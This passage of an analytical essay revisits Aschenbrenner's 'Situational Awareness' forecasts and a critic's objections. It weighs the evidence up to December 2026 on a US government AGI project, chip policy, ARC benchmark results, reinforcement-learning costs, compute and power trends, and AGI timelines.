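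A separate objection is that the government could stay ahead without taking over the industry. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* (2024) argues that this depends on what kind of product AGI is. If it is a single finished weapon, like the atomic bomb, the state has to control the whole effort to keep it secret, but if it is "intelligence on tap" that thousands of products use, the state only needs to protect the military ones. Most military technology already works this way. An air force can keep a fighter's design secret without owning the companies that make its steel and computer chips.

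### The commission's Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, five months after the essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project-style initiative to develop AI at least as smart as humans. The commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, stressed partnerships between government and business but didn't say how to invest the money, as Martina and Tong reported in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (2024). Larks (2024) shared the story on the EA Forum under the same headline, and much of the discussion was about whether effective altruists were partly to blame.

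sapphire reported crying about the news all day and wrote that "we contributed to this". sapphire said that many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essay, but that the groundwork predated it. MichaelDickens thought the commission's recommendations were very bad but didn't feel responsible for them. akash agreed that Aschenbrenner had probably been influential but asked whether the movement had made him write his chapter on China, since most effective altruists seemed to oppose anything that might start a great-power war. Habryka answered that a "non-trivial fraction" of Aschenbrenner's influence and intellectual growth did come from the movement, whose members included mentors such as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

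Karthik Tadepalli made a more specific accusation against the many AI policy people in the movement who had supported export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China. Tadepalli called such controls a declaration of hostility that forces the two economies apart and makes an arms race cheaper and more tempting, and concluded that anyone who backs them must find an arms race acceptable. Habryka wouldn't go that far but had also thought the controls would make a race more likely. Tadepalli's inference seems too strong to me. Someone could support the controls hoping that China would fall too far behind to race, though they would be gambling on how China responds.

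Nobody in the Larks thread showed that the commission had taken its idea from Aschenbrenner. The Manhattan Project is the obvious comparison for any large secret technology programme, so the commission could easily have thought of it without him. David Mathers suggested that Ivanka Trump sharing the essay on Twitter might matter more than the commission, because her father cares so much about personal loyalty. MathiasKB asked how often Congress follows the commission's top recommendation, but nobody answered.

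Some critics also doubted the commission's view of China. Sharmake, another commenter in the thread, compared it to the missile gap and saw very little evidence that China was racing to AGI. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), by a freelance journalist, called the commission's evidence "threadbare". Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, agreed with the commission that American leadership in AGI was vital, but thought the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model and preferred the Apollo programme, which involved the whole of society. Such a public effort would also come closer to the legitimacy JWS demanded, though it would give up much of the secrecy that Aschenbrenner considers essential.

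### What the two governments have done

As of December 2026, the United States hasn't announced anything that amounts to The Project. The closest candidate is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched with an executive order in November 2025. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform from government data and the national laboratories' supercomputers, to speed up research in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and materials. The department works with AI companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google remain separate and still develop and control their own most advanced models. Aschenbrenner expected the government to be in charge by 2027 or 2028, so he could still be right.

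American policy on chips has also been less consistent than his story suggests. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The government would be unlikely to let China buy the hardware to build superintelligence if it expected superintelligence within a few years and thought it would decide the balance of power.

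China's government discouraged or delayed imports of the H200, which was odd for a country in a desperate race. It apparently cared more about building up Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, than about getting as much computing power as possible straight away. This is weaker evidence against such a race than it looks, since a country preparing for a long contest would also want its own chips. Still, Chinese spending on AI appears to be far below American spending, and there is no public sign of a state programme to reach AGI first.

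Aschenbrenner's claims about theft and Chinese competence have better evidence behind them. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips. Smugglers have reportedly taken about $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have also made technical advances of their own, and the best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, though they are some months behind the leading American models. Aschenbrenner was right to warn against underestimating these developers. But they give away their trained models, which is strange for a country to allow if it regards them as the key to military dominance.

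The US and Chinese governments both describe AI as an area of strategic competition, and in February 2026 neither joined an international declaration on the responsible military use of AI. That fits the rivalry Aschenbrenner expected, but two countries can compete over military AI without either racing to build AGI.

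## How the forecasts of AI capability have fared, 2024 to December 2026

The case for a national project, and for fearing a race, depends on how capable AI becomes and how soon. In their post on the Chollet interview, JWS wrote that within a few years "reality will adjudicate for the most extreme hypotheses either way". Two and a half years later, there is plenty of evidence, starting with the ARC puzzles.

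### ARC since the interview

OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 20 December 2024. Chollet had already tested it on ARC puzzles that weren't online. It scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs. With about 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%, just above Chollet's figure for the average person. Chollet noted, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), that models had taken four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. Chollet also said o3 could adapt to new tasks, an ability "never seen before in the GPT-family models".

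o3's score was expensive. In its cheaper mode, o3 cost $6,677 to run on 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, as Willison noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. At 172 times that, the other mode, in which o3 made 1,024 attempts at every puzzle instead of six, comes to nearly $2,900 a puzzle. Yarrow, a commenter on Zach Stein-Perlman's Forum post *o3* (2024), found the result less exciting after reading that o3 had produced 43 million words per puzzle. But *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, written soon afterwards, pointed out that the cost of running models was falling about tenfold a year, so the price alone was a poor reason to dismiss the result.

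JWS had said they would definitely change their opinions if a system beat ARC within the limits of Chollet's prize competition. o3 ran outside those limits, so JWS could still have kept their view without contradicting themselves. In January 2025, Chollet wrote that passing ARC showed a system had something beyond "pure memorized skill" but revealed little about how close it was to human intelligence. This comment, which Yarrow copied into the same discussion, would have helped JWS's case. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test, which supported Chollet's point.

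By the end of 2026 models had caught up on that version too, and had come a long way on a third.

| Version | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, first version | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (o3, more expensive mode, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, standard setup, November 2026) |

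ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover by trying things. People could solve every environment when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Eight months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The difference recalls JWS's complaint that Greenblatt's prompts deserved much of the credit for GPT-4o's score. But the adapted setup can't explain Astra's 70.3%, or the 79% that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored with the standard setup.

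JWS cited low ARC scores as evidence that LLMs couldn't handle unfamiliar problems, but models no longer score low on ARC. The commenter who accused JWS of picking ARC because models hadn't beaten it yet was right to expect that models would beat it. The results also weaken the objection about fixed weights, because o3 could work out a puzzle's new rule without changing its weights. JWS's doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI is harder to dismiss, because it now applies to ARC itself. Later tests found that a model can get full marks on ARC-AGI-3 and still do poorly at a researcher's ordinary work.

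### Two readings of the reasoning models

Until 2024, companies mostly trained an LLM to predict text and then adjusted it towards answers that human raters preferred. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and then o3 added a large amount of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In outline, it works like this:

1. The model receives a problem, for example from a mathematics competition, and writes out its reasoning before giving an answer.
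2. A program compares the answer with the correct one.
3. If the answer is right, the training software adjusts the weights to make that kind of reasoning more likely. If it is wrong, the software makes it less likely.
4. The process repeats over a very large number of problems, and the model gets better at things like checking its steps and abandoning a bad approach.

A model trained this way can benefit from much longer reasoning. The company running it can then use more test-time compute by letting it write for longer, or by having it try the same problem many times and choosing one answer.

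This looks very much like the unhobbling that Aschenbrenner predicted. Philipp Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, credits him with forecasting a kind of model that didn't exist yet. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who has studied the economics of these models, found that reinforcement learning improved answers of a fixed length, but that most of the initial gain came from letting the model reason for about thirty times as long. That fits the idea of releasing an ability the model already partly had.

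The other reading is that the labs had found the new approach Chollet said they needed. Chollet called o3 "not merely an incremental improvement, but a genuine breakthrough" and treated it as different in kind from earlier LLMs. Hawk.Yang, a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post, agreed. People who argued about scaling before 2024 had mostly meant larger networks and more training data, and Hawk.Yang thought it "a bit of a rhetorical sleight of hand" to call a new reasoning strategy scaling as well. Another commenter, tobycrisford, had found Chollet's arguments convincing until then. They accepted that Chollet might still be right about simple scaling, but thought the news was equally important either way, and that it was now much less plausible that AGI was a century away.

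tobycrisford's point seems right where dates are concerned. Chollet was correct that larger LLMs weren't enough, but Aschenbrenner had never claimed they were, and he had named the missing piece in advance. JWS had expected a breakthrough to be much harder than building larger models, but o1 came out three months later. It doesn't follow that every other missing piece will arrive as promptly. Hawk.Yang listed permanent memory and long projects among the remaining problems, and wanted to see whether the method worked on tasks without a clear way to check the answer.

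### What reinforcement learning costs

Ord argued in October 2025 that this source of progress was about to become very expensive. He used OpenAI's published charts of its models' scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. With 100 times as much test-time compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much, or twice as many OOMs as with test-time compute.

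Ord then compared this with the jumps between GPT generations, each of which took about 100 times as much training compute. Estimates by Jones and by Epoch AI suggest that matching such a jump takes around 1,000 times as much test-time compute. Matching it would therefore take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Aschenbrenner had assumed a slightly better rate for test-time compute. He counted 4 extra OOMs of it as worth 3 OOMs of training compute, but at Ord's rate they would be worth about 2.7.

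The early gains were cheap only because the companies had started with almost no reinforcement learning. In Ord's illustration, OpenAI used ten times as much of it for o3 as for o1, which raised the total cost of training by less than a tenth. But in July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on ordinary training. From there, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive, and each further tenfold increase multiplies the cost by nearly ten. Ord concluded that companies would have to rely on longer reasoning, which they pay for every time someone uses the model. He thought this lengthened AI timelines.

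Progress didn't slow noticeably in 2026, at least on tests like ARC-AGI-3, though Ord's analysis would have explained a slowdown well. In October 2026 Google DeepMind attributed an unusually good result for its Gemini 4 Argon model partly to more computing power, so more compute could evidently still improve ability. Ord's calculation also holds the training method constant, whereas Aschenbrenner expected half of the yearly growth in effective compute to come from better methods. The evidence was also weak, because OpenAI had left the numbers off the horizontal axis of the main chart and Ord had to infer the scale from its shape. The argument that extra thinking costs money on every task still matters, because a drop-in remote worker that costs more than a person wouldn't replace many people.

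### Computing power, money and electricity

Aschenbrenner's estimates of physical compute have held up reasonably well. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 12 to 63 times his estimate for GPT-4, or 1.1 to 1.8 orders of magnitude more. Grok 4 came out a little over two years after GPT-4, and his trend of half an order of magnitude a year would give an increase of slightly more than one order of magnitude over that time.

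Aschenbrenner's forecasts for electricity are more ambitious. He expected the largest training cluster to need about 1 gigawatt in 2026, 10 in 2028 and 100 in 2030, when it would cost over a trillion dollars. Companies' plans are compatible with the 2028 figure. Meta is planning a 7.5-gigawatt site in Louisiana, according to Dubach, and a data centre for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates is eventually meant to reach 5 gigawatts, though its owners planned only 0.2 for the third quarter of 2026.

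The 2030 figure of a 100-gigawatt cluster looks far too high. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects all the world's data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by then, roughly twice what they used in 2025, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). A single 100-gigawatt cluster running constantly would use 876 of those terawatt-hours, leaving 124 for all other data centres. The agency bases its projection on governments' stated policies, so a crash programme could exceed it, but the agency also describes delays in connecting to the grid and a shortage of power equipment. Dubach praises Aschenbrenner for seeing that power rather than chips would hold back construction in America. He was only partly right, because the IEA also lists memory and chip packaging as constraints.

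Several people have scored the essay as a whole. Dubach, using evidence up to May 2026, found that most of its forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, while most of the political ones hadn't. One success was Aschenbrenner's prediction that models would master GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a generation or two. The best score was about 60% when he wrote, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later reached 94.3%. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) graded three major predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to judge. It found one clear failure, the prediction that open-source models would fade. For *How did Leopold do?* (2026), Jamie Harris had Anthropic's model Claude do the substantive analysis and Google's Gemini criticise it.

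These scorecards should raise anyone's opinion of Aschenbrenner as a forecaster of computing trends. They are less useful for settling his dispute with JWS, who doubted that more computing power and higher exam scores would amount to AGI and could have accepted nearly all of the confirmed predictions.

### The job of an AI researcher

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, and writing code is a large part of the engineer's job in Aschenbrenner's test for AGI. AI has also made discoveries that few people expected so soon. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof by AI that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In December, an internal Anthropic model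 settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by finding a counterexample.

People who follow the field closely had underestimated AI progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits the writer's January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the writer thought the prediction had probably failed, though on a closer look the case was more ambiguous. The writer's forecast for software tasks had already looked too cautious by March.

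The proofs are strong evidence against JWS's prediction that new problems would stay difficult for systems built on LLMs. They also undermine the inference from Popper and Deutsch, since machines found proofs whose contents nobody could have predicted. But mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can check a proof. An AI researcher also has to decide which question is worth asking and whether a messy result means anything.

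Epoch AI tested something closer to that in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They struggled to pick out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

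These failings resemble what JWS had in mind when they called science creative and open-ended. The 17-point gap between models with similar benchmark scores also supports their complaint that benchmarks miss something important. But Epoch is one employer with one set of tasks, and 82% of a professional standard isn't far from a pass. An AI that falls slightly short of every employee could still do much of their work.

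Google DeepMind reported something similar in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It had found no significant speed-up in its overall progress. This is close to JWS's prediction that scientists would use LLMs as tools, but it doesn't refute the tenfold acceleration Aschenbrenner predicted, which he expected only after full automation. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been describing later models, or his wording may have been less careful than the October report's.

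By Aschenbrenner's test, AGI hasn't arrived, but he has nearly thirteen months left if "by 2027" includes the whole year.

### Current forecasts of AGI

Expectations of when AGI will arrive have changed repeatedly since the essay. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) recounted that many people in AI came to expect AGI very soon after o1 and o3, but in the second half of 2025 their forecasts moved to later dates than they had given before the reasoning models.

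Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is now close to Aschenbrenner's date. On 25 November 2026 he provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, Digg reported. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives much later dates. The institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

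The two forecasts may differ more than the beliefs behind them. Beating excellent professionals in every such occupation is a much higher bar than Legg's minimal version, and probably higher than Aschenbrenner's, since an AI could automate AI research while remaining worse than the best lawyers. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before the autumn's proofs, and Legg works for a company that is trying to build AGI. Even so, a forecaster who expects the broader milestone around 2050 probably doesn't expect automated researchers to produce superintelligence in the late 2020s.

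### JWS's later statements

JWS continued to write about AI for about a year after the interview. In late 2024 they expected AI to cause significant technological and social disruption in the coming decades, and had come to see alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people intend, mainly as a question of political philosophy. In a comment apparently from spring 2025, JWS wrote that the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, expected AI to matter enormously within a few decades but considered the risks overrated. JWS called their own views "at least somewhat similar". These views are compatible with JWS's 2024 scepticism about AGI within three years, though they give AI a much larger role than the word "sceptic" might suggest.

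JWS's fullest later statement about forecasting was a June 2025 comment on titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). "AI 2027" is a scenario in which AI soon begins to improve itself very quickly. JWS, who had read a draft of titotal's critique, argued that the scenario's forecasting model would persuade only people who already accepted its assumptions. They noted that METR's well-known curve showing growth in the length of tasks AI can complete had just 11 data points, which many different curves could fit. In another comment, they rejected the idea that a rough model is always better than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one.

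The same argument works against counting OOMs, at least where Aschenbrenner goes from four GPT models to a claim about expert researchers. It works less well against the trends in computing power, which are based on much more data and have mostly continued. JWS could think of few ways to resolve such disagreements apart from letting "reality adjudicate the winners", and had written much the same a year earlier.

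JWS stopped posting on the Forum, apparently in mid-2025. In their farewell, *On Stepping away from the Forum and "EA"*, they said they had become more involved in AI safety professionally but still held "fairly unorthodox" positions. No later statement from them has turned up about whether the results of 2026 changed their mind.
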